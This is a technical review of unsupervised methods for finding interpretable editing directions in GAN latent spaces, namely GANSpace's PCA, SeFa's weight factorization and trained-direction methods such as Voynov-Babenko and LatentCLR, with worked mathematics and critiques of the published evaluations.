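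The training photographs limit what the components can change. None of the FFHQ components moves the face across the picture, because the faces in that dataset are all aligned. To see what the smaller components add, Härkönen and colleagues removed all but the first 100 components from random codes. The faces kept nearly all their overall detail, and restoring the other 412 components changed shape and tone slightly.

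Härkönen and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates are independent. PCA makes coordinates uncorrelated, but they could still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. The researchers measured mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one coordinate provides about another. For each pair of coordinates, they sorted a million codes into a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They found between 0 and 0.3 bits of mutual information, while each coordinate's entropy, the information it contains on its own, was 6.9 to 8.7 bits. They concluded that the coordinates are very nearly independent.

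The entropies are a poor baseline for the mutual information because they depend on cell size. Halving the cell width adds one bit to each entropy but barely changes the true mutual information. A better baseline is the estimate that the same procedure would give for independent coordinates. This estimate is above zero because a million samples spread over a million cells fill the grid unevenly, which looks like dependence. For two independent Gaussian coordinates with entropies of 8.7 bits, it is about 0.25 bits.

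The finding of near independence therefore holds up, at least for pairs of coordinates.

Independent coordinates can still control the same attribute, because entanglement depends on how the generator turns codes into images. Components 0 and 1, for example, both control gender.

### Fixing eight coordinates and randomising the rest

To check that the components differ from arbitrary axes, Härkönen and colleagues took one code from a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, kept its first eight principal coordinates and replaced the other 504 with random values. The cats' pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while fur and background varied. When they replaced the first eight instead and kept the other 504, colour and appearance stayed roughly constant and the pose changed.

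They then repeated the test with eight randomly chosen axes. Almost everything changed when they fixed those eight and randomised the rest, while randomising only those eight had almost no effect.

Part of this contrast arises because the first eight components hold far more of the variance than eight random axes, which hold 8/512 on average, or 1.6 per cent. Randomising the components therefore moves the code further. A fairer control would enlarge the random moves to match. The supplement comes close by showing random directions scaled up until their effects are visible. Each of them mixes pose with appearance, which supports the claim that PCA separates the two in the cat model.

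The separation is weaker for faces. In the original StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, randomising the first ten components also changed the person's identity. Härkönen and colleagues note that the first components often include changes of style when the training images are aligned. Alignment removes much of the geometric variation, so other kinds of variation appear among the first components.

### Applying a component to some layers only

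Many components become more selective when the editor applies them to only some of the generator's layers. In a layer-wise edit, the chosen layers receive w + αvₖ and the others receive w. The edited code is therefore a point in W+, although the direction comes from W.

Component 1 of the FFHQ model, the standard example, turns the head and changes gender when applied to all 18 layers. Applied only to layers 0 to 2, the three coarsest, it mostly turns the head, and Härkönen and colleagues found that gender expression and identity changed less. Component 4 changes lighting, age and hairstyle together, but mainly lighting when restricted to layers 5 to 17. Component 10 changes hair colour when applied to layers 7 and 8.

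If one component changes two attributes, layer-wise edits can separate them only when they act through different layers. Even with these edits, Härkönen and colleagues found that some attributes remained linked, probably because of the training photographs. For example, changing a car's type also changed its background. They also found that some edits had no effect on some faces.

Härkönen and colleagues also found controls for clouds, foliage and time of day by separately changing the copies of the code that BigGAN-deep feeds to its layers. Unlike StyleGAN, BigGAN is never trained with different codes mixed between layers, and they judged its layer inputs to be more entangled.

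Choosing layers also adds to the work of labelling. With 18 layers, there are 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so the first 20 components give 3,420 candidate edits. The software lets the user set the first and last layer for each slider and name the result.

### The comparison with supervised directions

Härkönen and colleagues compared their edits with directions from two supervised methods, that of Jahanian and colleagues for BigGAN and that of Shen and colleagues for StyleGAN. They showed the results as pictures side by side, with no classifier scores. They picked the matching edits by hand, searching through components and layers in their own software. These are the edits they picked for the original StyleGAN.

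| Attribute | Trained on FFHQ | Trained on CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | component 9, layers 0–6 | component 7, layers 0–6 |
| Gender | component 0, layers 2–5 | component 1, layers 0–1 |
| Smile | component 44, layer 3 | component 14, layer 3 |
| Glasses | component 12, layers 0–1 | component 5, layer 0 |

GANSpace reports that its pose edit looked very similar to the supervised one. Its smile edit on FFHQ was more entangled than the supervised edit and removed a microphone and some hair. The gender edit on CelebA-HQ was highly entangled under both methods, and strong settings of the glasses edit caused inconsistencies. In BigGAN, the zoom edits were similar, and GANSpace's edit for shifting an object across the picture was less entangled than the supervised one.

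The pictures are good evidence that edits resembling the supervised ones exist among the components, but weak evidence of how selective or general those edits are, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and chose the closest match. A user without a target in mind might not pick out layer 3 of component 44 and label it "smile".

### Does large variance mean a meaningful attribute?

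One reason for doubt is that a rare attribute may add little variance. Suppose a share p of the faces has an attribute, and the average code of the faces with it lies a distance d from the average code of those without it. This difference adds d²p(1 − p) to the variance along the line between the two averages. That is 0.25d² if half the faces have the attribute, 0.0475d² (about a fifth as much) if one in twenty has it, and 0.0099d² (about a twenty-fifth as much) if one in a hundred has it.

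The hand-picked edits do not follow this pattern. Smiles are much more common than glasses in celebrity portraits, yet the smile edit comes from a later component than the glasses edit in both models. W also doesn't seem to contain separate groups of this kind. Härkönen and colleagues found that each coordinate's distribution in StyleGAN2 has a single peak, with no separate cluster for faces with glasses. Rarity alone doesn't determine a component's rank, though the exact ranks mean little because several components can produce versions of the same effect.

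A more basic problem is that variance depends on the units of W, which are partly arbitrary. If we multiply one coordinate of w by 10 and divide the matching weights in every layer's affine map by 10, the generator will produce exactly the same images, but PCA will now rank that coordinate near the top. A direction with large variance in W therefore need not change the image much.

StyleGAN2's training favours generators in which equal steps in W change the image by equal amounts, so variance in W should roughly follow the amount of change in the pixels. Turning a head changes far more pixels than smiling does, but people care about smiles for reasons unrelated to how much of the image they change. This may be why an edit that Härkönen and colleagues labelled "smile–disgust" in StyleGAN2 comes from principal component 43.

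The other reason for doubt is that one component can mix several attributes. Suppose two attributes have perpendicular directions in W, variances of 1 and a correlation of r. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix lie at 45 degrees to both directions, with variances of 1 + r and 1 − r, so even a tiny correlation makes each component an equal mixture of the two attributes. The mixing is weaker when the variances differ. With variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the first component lies 11 degrees from the first attribute's direction.

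The same problem appears outside GANs in *PCA-VAE* (2026), which builds the ordering by variance into a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Moving its eighth component in one direction tends to make a face both sadder and more masculine, which the paper attributes to combinations of these attributes in the training data.

### Choosing other axes in the same space

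Directions chosen by variance may mix attributes, and a different criterion might separate them. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found GANSpace's edits highly entangled and replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding axes whose coordinates are statistically independent. Judging by eye, they found the edits less entangled with 100 components. They also found directions for weight, brightness and background that they had not found with PCA.

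Their measurements provide less evidence about entanglement. They applied one random edit to each of 1,000 images and measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the edited images and the originals. FID is lower when two sets of images are more alike, so an edit that changed nothing would get the best possible score. For StyleGAN2 and moderate edits, PCA scored 25.26, while ICA scored 25.48 with 20 components and 20.13 with 100. ICA also faces a theoretical difficulty, because it can identify the axes only if at most one coordinate is Gaussian, and the coordinates of W look close to Gaussian and are already nearly independent.

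Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, tested the choice of axes more directly. They kept the subspace spanned by GANSpace's leading components and rotated the axes within it to agree, on average, with the directions of greatest variation around individual codes. Using 40 attribute classifiers and 10,000 generated faces, they computed the DCI score, which measures how well single axes match single attributes. Rotation raised the score from 0.312 to 0.336, and choosing a new subspace as well raised it to 0.350. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from rotating the axes alone, which suggests that variance works better for finding a useful subspace than for dividing it into attributes.

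### Local components instead of global ones

PCA over all of W uses the same axes for every code. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead computed a separate set of directions at each code. Near a code z, the mapping network is approximately a linear map given by its Jacobian J, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation c to z therefore gives w a covariance of about c²JJᵀ. The eigenvectors of JJᵀ are the principal components of the resulting values of w, and a singular value decomposition of J gives them without sampling, in about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

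If W had the same structure everywhere, these local directions would agree from code to code. Choi and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces that the leading directions span. The subspaces at two random codes differed much more than those at two neighbouring codes, but less than two random subspaces would. GANSpace's global subspace was closer to the local subspaces than local subspaces at random codes were to each other. The global components therefore capture a real but limited agreement among the local directions. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) turns this kind of disagreement into a score that needs no labels, and reports that the score correlates strongly with how well global directions work.

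This doesn't necessarily contradict the simple, nearly Gaussian distribution that Härkönen and colleagues found. They examined only one or two coordinates at a time, and such views of 512-dimensional data often look Gaussian even when the data has a complicated structure. The overall distribution also doesn't determine how the mapping network stretches codes near any given point.

Local and global methods both kept images realistic for small moves, and the practical difference between them was largest for long moves. Along GANSpace's first two components, images broke down as the distance in W approached 12 units, whereas the local directions kept them realistic for longer. In one example, GANSpace's glasses edit also raised the head, and the closest local direction did not. However, 12 units is probably more than four standard deviations even along the largest component, and Härkönen and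 colleagues had already put the realistic range of their early components at two standard deviations.

A local direction computed at one face may not have the same effect on another, so a name given at the first face may not carry over. Global components remain in use partly for this reason. *DragGANSpace* (2025) applies PCA to StyleGAN's W+ to reduce the number of values an editing program must adjust. It finds that the proportion of variance each component explains stays the same however many layers it includes, and takes this as a sign that the layers encode features progressively. If the sampled codes come straight from the mapping network, a simpler explanation is that every layer receives the same w, so stacking copies multiplies every variance by the same number.

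*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) takes an intermediate approach, with one set of components for each neighbourhood of codes. It chooses the neighbourhood size by tracking how the spread of the codes in each direction changes as the radius grows. Spread along real dimensions of variation grows in proportion to the radius, spread due to curvature grows with its square, and spread due to noise stays roughly constant. The method then covers the sampled codes with overlapping balls of a suitable radius and runs PCA inside each one.

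On a StyleGAN2 trained on wild animals, six local components reproduced the codes more accurately than eight global ones. Some of that gain comes from choosing the neighbourhood, which places the user near the right kind of animal before they move any slider. Accurate reproduction also doesn't show that a component controls only one attribute.

Li and colleagues also asked 15 university students to recreate six target images with each of two interfaces, their own local interface and GANSlider, which has sliders for global components. Accuracy was comparable, but the local interface took more interactions and more time. Participants found the local interface easier to start with and the global sliders easier for fine adjustments. They had trouble telling which visual feature a control would change in both interfaces, and some asked for labels.

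## Directions from the generator's weights

GANSpace has to draw samples because it measures variance across a distribution of codes. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) proposed computing directions from a trained generator's weights alone, which requires no sampling. The method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), looks for the directions that most change the output of a single layer.

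### The largest change after one layer

In most GANs, the first layer that reads the latent code is affine:

y = Az + b

Here A is a matrix of weights, b is a constant vector and y is the layer's output. In Progressive GAN, A turns the 512 numbers of z into 8,192. Replacing z with z + αn gives

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn does not depend on z, so the edit changes this layer's output in the same way for every starting code. Shen and Zhou infer that A should contain the essential information about how the images vary, and they look for the unit vector n that makes An as long as possible.

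The squared length of An is nᵀAᵀAn. Because AᵀA is symmetric, it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Any unit vector n is a sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … whose squared coefficients add up to 1, which gives

‖An‖² = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight falls on λ₁, so the best direction is v₁. The eigenvectors are also the right singular vectors of A, and the square roots of the eigenvalues are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on.

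The calculation takes less than a second per model. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* independently derived the same vectors and computed them in 327 milliseconds for a BigGAN-deep that makes 512-pixel images. It timed GANSpace at 14 hours on that model, though Härkönen and colleagues reported an hour and a half for their own BigGAN procedure.

### The missing constraint

To find k directions at once, Shen and Zhou maximise the sum ‖An₁‖² + … + ‖Anₖ‖² and require only that each vector has length 1. Setting every vector to v₁ maximises this objective as written, because nothing links the vectors and v₁ is the best choice for each. If the two largest eigenvalues are 9 and 4, two copies of v₁ score 18, while v₁ and v₂ score 13.

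Setting the derivative to zero shows only that each nᵢ is an eigenvector, so it does not rule out duplicate directions. To get distinct directions, Shen and Zhou take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This choice is sensible, but it does not follow from their objective.

We can solve this by requiring the directions to be perpendicular. No perpendicular set scores higher than the top k eigenvectors, but other sets can score the same. With eigenvalues 9 and 4, for example, the vectors (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2 are perpendicular and score 6.5 each, for the same total of 13 as v₁ and v₂. The requirement therefore determines the subspace that the directions span, but not the directions themselves. To determine those too, we can choose them one at a time, each time taking the direction n that makes An longest among those perpendicular to the ones already chosen. This gives v₁,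 v₂ and so on, if no two eigenvalues are equal.

The flaw does not affect SeFa's published edits, which use the correct eigenvectors. But the choice of axes matters in practice. When Choi and colleagues rotated GANSpace's axes within a fixed subspace, the axes matched attributes better.

### Which layers to factorize

For StyleGAN, SeFa takes the matrices that convert w into the style parameters of the chosen layers and stacks them on top of one another to form one tall matrix A. The objective then becomes a sum over layers,

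‖An‖² = ‖A₁n‖² + ‖A₂n‖² + …

so the method finds the direction in W with the largest total effect on the styles of those layers. Choosing other layers gives other directions. For a StyleGAN trained on cars, Shen and Zhou found that the bottom layers mostly gave rotation, the middle layers shape and the top layers colour.

Layers with more feature maps count for more in this sum. A StyleGAN2 layer that takes in 512 feature maps contributes 16 times as many rows to A as a layer that takes in 32. Larger weights also count for more, but Zhang and Schomaker (2022) point out in *OptGAN* that implementations of SeFa usually normalize A first. Normalization commonly scales each row to length 1, so that every style parameter has equal weight.

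Normalizing the rows of A makes sense in StyleGAN2 because the style parameters multiply convolution weights. We could multiply one row and its constant by 10, divide the matching convolution weights by 10, and get exactly the same images. Without normalization, SeFa would then give that style parameter 100 times as much weight. The drawback of normalizing is that a parameter that hardly responds to w counts as much as one that responds strongly.

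BigGAN needs a separate factorization for each block because each block receives its own chunk of 20 numbers. Each factorization therefore gives at most 20 perpendicular directions. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* shows that the chunks control different attributes. Copying the first chunk from another image transferred pose, even between object classes, and copying the fourth to sixth chunks transferred colour within a class.

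### Where weights and samples give the same directions

GANSpace and SeFa use different criteria but lead to the same directions when applied to a linear first layer with isotropic codes. The covariance of z is then the identity matrix, so the covariance of y is AAᵀ. Its eigenvectors are uₖ = Avₖ/σₖ, with eigenvalues σₖ². The layer's k-th principal component is therefore SeFa's k-th direction mapped through the layer.

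To get back to Z, GANSpace regresses the codes on each sample's coordinate along the component, which is

xₖ = uₖᵀ(y − b) = σₖvₖᵀz

With unlimited samples, the regression gives

E[xₖz] / E[xₖ²] = σₖvₖ / σₖ² = vₖ / σₖ

This vector points along vₖ. Sampling adds only noise here, so the weights are the better source.

*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* nevertheless reports that the two methods give different results in BigGAN. It moved codes three units along each of the first 50 directions and measured LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the features of an image-recognition network. The average was 0.054 for its own directions and 0.033 for GANSpace's. The gap probably arises because the paper applied GANSpace to features deeper in the network, where the derivation no longer holds. The paper presents the figures as evidence that its directions have more diverse effects, but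 they measure how much each edit changes an image, and all 50 edits could make the same large change.

### Where they differ in W

The derivation relies on Z being isotropic, which W is not. Suppose W has two dimensions, its codes have the covariance matrix diag(4, 1), and the layer's weights are A = diag(1, 1.5).

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the codes w | 4 | 1 |
| Squared change in y for a step of length 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
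| Variance of the output y | 4 | 2.25 |

PCA on W picks the first axis and SeFa picks the second. In this example, PCA's choice is also the axis along which the output varies most. Codes typically lie 2 units from the mean along the first axis but only 1 unit along the second, which more than makes up for the output's weaker response per unit along the first.

PCA's direction does not always produce the larger output variance. If the second weight were 3 instead of 1.5, the output variance would be 4 along PCA's direction and 9 along SeFa's. In general, the covariance of y is AΣAᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of w. PCA on W uses only Σ, and SeFa uses only A.

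The units of W are arbitrary, which can mislead PCA and also affects SeFa, but in the opposite direction. Multiplying one coordinate of w by 10 and dividing the matching column of A by 10 makes the squared change that SeFa computes for that coordinate 100 times smaller, while the images and the variance of y stay the same. PCA on the style parameters, followed by regression back to W, would avoid this problem but would require sampling.

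Zhang and Schomaker claim more broadly that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA give almost identical results if GANSpace draws enough samples. Their argument treats the rows of A as data points. If the average row is zero, the covariance of the rows is AᵀA up to a constant factor, so SeFa is close to PCA on the weights when the average row is small. But this argument doesn't involve the distribution of the codes, so it can't show that SeFa agrees with PCA on sampled codes. That agreement holds for a generator like theirs, which passes Gaussian codes into a linear layer, but fails in W.

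### From a large change to a meaningful one

On the project page for SeFa, Shen and Zhou argue that the first layer filters out negligible directions and highlights those critical for making the image. If a generator uses the code only in its first layer and An = 0, the edit can't change the image, because that layer's output stays the same. But a large An doesn't necessarily produce a large change in the image, because the later layers may shrink it.

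Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, measure the change in the image itself. For a small step,

‖G(z + αn) − G(z)‖² ≈ α²nᵀJᵀJn

where J is the Jacobian of the whole generator, from code to pixels. If the code enters only at the first layer, then J = BA, where B is the Jacobian of all the later layers. SeFa in effect ignores B. Suppose A = diag(2, 1) and B = diag(0.1, 3). SeFa would choose the first axis, but a step along the second axis would change the image 15 times as much.

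Demodulation in StyleGAN2 can also cancel a change in style parameters. If An is proportional to the current style parameters of a layer with demodulation, SeFa measures a large change in that layer, but the image stays almost the same.

Even a large change in the pixels need not correspond to an attribute, an objection that SeFa shares with ranking directions by variance.

SeFa's clearest failure on Progressive GAN is eyeglasses, for which it found no direction. Shen and Zhou's scores for glasses are identical to those for gender. They explain that glasses are too small a variation to satisfy the objective. This is plausible, since glasses probably affect only a few cells of the first layer's 4 × 4 grid, whereas turning the head affects nearly all of them.

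On StyleGAN, however, Shen and Zhou show a SeFa direction for glasses and use SeFa to remove glasses from real photographs. SeFa may find this direction because StyleGAN lets the user factorize a few layers at a time, so glasses compete with fewer other changes. But the two models also differ in their latent spaces and training photographs, and the examples don't show which differences are responsible.

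### The study with ten annotators

Shen and Zhou also asked ten annotators to judge SeFa's directions in generators trained on five datasets, and reported the results as pairs of counts. For each dataset, they generated 2,000 images and edited them along the top 50 eigenvectors from each of three groups of layers.

| Dataset | Bottom layers (0–1) | Middle layers (2–5) | Top layers (6 and up) |
|---|---|---|---|
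| Anime faces | 12/12 | 26/26 | 38/50 |
| Cats | 14/15 | 21/28 | 47/50 |
| Cars | 10/10 | 16/22 | 22/34 |
| Churches | 15/15 | 18/26 | 48/50 |
| Streetscapes | 9/9 | 12/18 | 15/36 |

The caption seems to describe the two numbers in the wrong order. It says the first counts directions that cause an obvious change and the second counts directions that are semantically meaningful. In the top layers of the streetscape model, that would mean at least 21 directions have a meaning without causing any obvious change. It makes more sense that 36 of the 50 directions cause an obvious change and 15 of those have a recognisable meaning. Reversing the order also explains why the first number never exceeds the second.

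On that reading, 401 of the 750 directions changed the image obviously and 323 were meaningful. In the bottom layers, only 61 of 250 directions had an obvious effect, but annotators found a meaning in 60 of them. In the top layers, 220 had an obvious effect and 170 were meaningful. If the caption is right instead, 401 directions were meaningful rather than 323.

The study didn't include random directions for comparison, so it can't show how much the factorization contributed. Shen and Zhou also don't report how often the annotators agreed. The question doesn't test selectivity, because a direction that changes age and gender together could still count as meaningful.

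*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* compares its directions with random ones, but only in pictures. In BigGAN, each of five random directions mixed several effects, such as rotation, zoom and background, while the singular vectors each showed one prominent change. But the paper shows only directions that have the same effect in every class. It omits others, such as one that changes day to night in one class and the background in another, so the pictures are weak evidence of how general a typical singular vector is.

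### Convolutions and image regions

SeFa factorizes only the layers that take the latent code as input, which leaves out most of a generator's convolutions. A convolution is also a linear map, so we can apply the same calculation to it. Progressive GAN's first layer is itself a convolution, with a single position in its input, and flattening its weights gives the matrix A.

For a deeper convolution, the direction is a vector c with one number for each incoming feature map, and the best c depends on whether we add it at one position or at every position. A 3 × 3 convolution has nine weight matrices, K₁ to K₉, one for each offset between input and output positions. Adding c at one position changes the output at nine positions, with a total squared change of ‖K₁c‖² + … + ‖K₉c‖². Adding c at every position changes the output by (K₁ + … + K₉)c at each position away from the edges.

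These two objectives can have different solutions. For example, the nine matrices of an edge-detecting convolution can sum to zero, in which case the convolution responds strongly to a change at one position but not at all to a uniform change.

Using deeper convolutions is also less simple than SeFa. The vector c belongs to the feature maps, so an editor must add it inside the generator or find a latent code that has a similar effect. In StyleGAN2, the style parameters rescale the convolution weights separately for each image, so the best c can vary with the starting code.

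The region-based method of Zhu and colleagues covers all the layers at once, because it uses the Jacobian of the whole generator. It splits the Jacobian into J_f for the pixels inside a chosen region and J_b for the pixels outside it. A good direction for local editing should change the inside a lot and the outside little, so the method looks for the n that maximises

nᵀJ_fᵀJ_f n / nᵀJ_bᵀJ_b n

Zhu and colleagues find the direction by solving a generalized eigenvalue problem, J_fᵀJ_f n = λJ_bᵀJ_b n, which still requires no training. In principle, choosing a region that covers the eyes should make a direction for glasses easier to find, because changes to the pose or background no longer outrank it. The drawback is that the Jacobian depends on the starting code, whereas A is the same for all codes.

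### A shift or zoom chosen in advance

The weights can also give a direction for a change that the user specifies, as long as the change is geometric. The output of BigGAN's first layer already has a spatial layout, a 4 × 4 grid for 128-pixel images, so moving the grid by one cell should move the picture by about a quarter of its width. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* looks for the vector q that makes the layer's output for z + q as close as possible to the shifted output for z, averaged over all codes. If P is the matrix that shifts the grid, and D is a diagonal matrix that ignores cells with no counterpart after the shift, the answer is

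q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)b

The average code is zero, so b is the layer's average output and (P − I)b is the change the shift makes to that average. The formula finds the code whose effect on the layer best matches that change. The paper tested the result on 100 classes with 30,000 images each, using an object detector to measure the size and position of objects. The effects on zoom and position were similar to those of the directions Jahanian and colleagues trained.

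Zooming in on dogs with BigGAN also tends to centre them, because the model generates large dogs mostly in the middle of the picture. To reduce this shift, the paper's method moves the latent code along a circle that keeps its length constant. Only two of the code's coordinates change, one along the zoom direction and one along the singular vector with the weakest effect. The average sideways shift was 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the three other paths tested, though the zoom was slightly weaker.

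### Other axes and retrained weights

Zhang and Schomaker keep SeFa's weight matrix but replace the eigenvectors with independent components that are constrained to be perpendicular. They argue that directions for separate attributes should be fully independent instead of merely uncorrelated. However, this independence is a statistical property of the numbers in the weight matrix, and doesn't imply that the attributes in the images will change independently. When Zhang and Schomaker applied the method to DiverGAN, which generates images from text descriptions, the background usually changed along with the intended attribute, so they added a training step to suppress this.

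Two other methods change the generator so that its weights have convenient directions. *EigenGAN* (2021) builds a small set of perpendicular directions into each layer before training. In *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery* (2023), Song, Zhang and colleagues start from a trained StyleGAN. They argue that SeFa mixes attributes because the singular values of A fall off steeply, so the first few directions account for most of the change.

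To fix this, they replace A with a matrix that has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, then train the generator for a further 1 per cent of the original number of steps to restore image quality. To test this on faces, they measured how strongly movement along each direction correlated with six properties, scaled so that the six values add up to 1. The glasses direction had a value of 0.88 for glasses, compared with 0.23 for SeFa on the original model. SeFa's glasses direction correlated slightly more with the person's identity (0.27) than with glasses. For the age direction, the value for age rose from 0.22 to 0.67.

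Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to orthogonality, but equal singular values can't determine which directions control individual attributes. The new matrix is A = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ, where the u's and v's are its left and right singular vectors. Rotating the ten v's among themselves, and the ten u's in the same way, leaves A unchanged. The generator therefore makes the same images and has the same training loss whether each vᵢ controls one attribute or a mixture of ten. The separation must come from something else, possibly the original singular vectors that Song and colleagues started from, or the smaller number of directions. The improved scores also come from a retrained generator, so they don't show that SeFa missed equally selective directions in the original StyleGAN.

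## Directions trained to be told apart by their effects

Variance scores a direction by the spread of the codes along it, and weight size scores it by the change it makes in one layer. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) proposed judging a whole set of directions by whether a second network, given an image before and after an edit, can identify which direction produced the change. They reasoned that a random direction usually changes several things at once, so the effects of different random directions overlap.

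### The matrix and the reconstructor

The candidate directions are the K columns of a matrix A. For each training example, the method draws a random code z, one column aₖ and a shift ε between −6 and 6, then generates two images, G(z) and G(z + εaₖ). The second network, called the reconstructor, takes both images and predicts k and ε. The loss is

L_cl(k, k̂) + λL_r(ε, ε̂)

where the hats mark predictions. The first term is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reconstructor gives to the right direction. The second is the absolute error in the shift, |ε − ε̂|, and λ is 0.25. Training adjusts A and the reconstructor together to lower the average loss, while the generator stays fixed.

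Without the shift term, a direction could achieve a perfect score by turning every image into the same picture. The reconstructor could identify the direction from that picture, but not how far the code had moved, because every shift would give the same result. Its best prediction would be a shift of zero, which is wrong by about 3 on average and adds 0.75 to the loss. A direction whose shift the reconstructor recovers exactly has a lower loss than that as long as the right index gets a probability above about 0.47. The shift term therefore penalises this kind of collapse but doesn't rule it out.

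Voynov and Babenko tested the term on a generator of handwritten digits. With λ = 0, collapsing directions appeared. The reconstructor identified the right direction 88 per cent of the time with both λ = 0 and λ = 0.25, but people found only 27 per cent of the directions interpretable with λ = 0, compared with 47 per cent with λ = 0.25. With λ = 2, the share was 25 per cent, and most directions had the same effect, such as zooming.

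The columns of A also need a fixed length. A very long shift moves a code so far that its starting point hardly matters, which also produces nearly identical images. Voynov and Babenko scaled each column to length 1 because the columns often grew very long otherwise. For some generators, they also required the columns to be perpendicular.

### What eleven raters accepted

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision rated the directions. For each direction, they looked at its effect on ten random codes and answered whether it worked consistently across them and whether it changed a single, easily interpreted factor. A direction counted as interpretable only if both answers were yes. The questions cover generality and selectivity, two of the three conditions for a semantic direction.

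The baselines were random perpendicular directions and the coordinate axes of the latent space. For these, the reconstructor was trained as usual while the directions stayed fixed. In the table, the first number is the reconstructor's accuracy in identifying the direction, and the second is the average rating, where 1 would mean every rater accepted every direction.

| Generator's training images | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Trained directions |
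|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46%, 0.06 | 48%, 0.00 | 88%, 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 85%, 0.00 | 89%, 0.00 | 99%, 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces (Progressive GAN) | 60%, 0.29 | 82%, 0.22 | 90%, 0.30 |
| ImageNet objects (BigGAN) | 76%, 0.19 | 66%, 0.66 | 85%, 0.69 |

Training helped a great deal on digits and anime faces. But the trained directions did hardly better than random ones on photographs of faces, and hardly better than the coordinate axes on BigGAN.

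The BigGAN axes probably do well because moving along one axis changes only one chunk of the code, so it is already a layer-wise edit, whereas a random direction changes all six chunks at once. This explanation fits the types of change that raters reported. They classed 83 per cent of the interpretable axes as changes of colour or texture, while 84 per cent of the interpretable random directions changed geometry, always by zooming. The trained directions were more varied, with 45 per cent changing geometry, 20 per cent colour and 35 per cent texture.

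The number of directions matters too. With 15 directions in BigGAN, the reconstructor was right 99 per cent of the time, but the average rating was only 0.30. With 120 directions, accuracy fell to 85 per cent and the rating rose to 0.69. Voynov and Babenko explain that a small set is easy to tell apart even when each direction mixes several factors, so training does little to separate the factors. Larger sets, however, often contain duplicates.

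The most useful discovery was a BigGAN direction that turns the background white and leaves the object unchanged. Few people would have thought to train a classifier for this. Voynov and Babenko used the white areas as automatic labels to train a network that finds the main object in real photographs, and it was competitive with other methods that had only image-level labels. But on pictures of coral reefs, which have no obvious foreground object, the direction blanks the whole image.

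As with other unsupervised methods, people name the directions after the method has found them. Voynov and Babenko sorted the directions by an automatic score for how natural each change looked, then went through the images by hand, which took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions. The score is only a rough guide, since on BigGAN it averaged 0.71 for both trained and random directions.

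### A contrastive loss on feature differences

*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) also trains directions to have distinguishable effects, but replaces the reconstructor with contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of examples that belong together and pushes the others apart.

LatentCLR applies each of K edits to each code in a batch, then runs the generator only as far as one chosen layer. Subtracting the features of the unedited code gives fᵢᵏ, the change that edit k makes to code i. The loss for this pair is

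−log [ Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(cos(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σⱼ Σₗ≠ₖ exp(cos(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in cosine. The top sum compares the same edit on different codes, and the bottom sum compares different edits. The loss is therefore low when an edit changes the features in the same way for every code and other edits change them in other ways.

With 32 edits, the average cosine between their effects can't fall below −1/31, so pushing the cosines down makes the effects roughly perpendicular on average. But LatentCLR's loss doesn't penalise a pair of exactly opposite effects, such as making a face older and making it younger. In Voynov and Babenko's method, by contrast, the shift takes both signs, so a direction and its opposite produce the same image pairs and the reconstructor can't tell them apart. LatentCLR also has no term for predicting the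 shift, so the limited step length is its main protection against collapse.

An edit in LatentCLR can be a fixed direction, or a direction computed from the starting code by a matrix or a small neural network. Training 100 edits in StyleGAN2 took about 12 minutes. The neural network version found three different kinds of smile.

Yüksel and colleagues compared their edits with those of GANSpace and SeFa on StyleGAN2 faces. They generated 500 images for each attribute, moved their latent codes in both directions, and scored the results with attribute classifiers.

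| Attribute (average score before editing) | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (0.74) | 0.05 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.11 to 0.99 |
| Age (0.27) | 0.23 to 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Lipstick (0.43) | 0.35 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.66 |

LatentCLR had the widest range for age and lipstick, and GANSpace for smiling. These differences are hard to interpret because step sizes don't convert directly between the methods, as Yüksel and colleagues acknowledge. The scores also cover only the attribute each edit was meant to change, so they don't show whether it changed others too. The evidence on side effects is visual. In pictures of huskies, for example, GANSpace's rotation tended to make the dog's tongue appear, and LatentCLR's did so less.

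In a separate study, 100 online workers judged the 32 BigGAN directions. Yüksel and colleagues report that participants found 82 per cent of them meaningful and saw an obvious change in 80.59 per cent. Both figures count "maybe" and missing answers as "yes", and the two figures seem to be swapped. If only "yes" answers are counted, participants saw an obvious change in 54 per cent of the directions and a meaningful one in 45 per cent.

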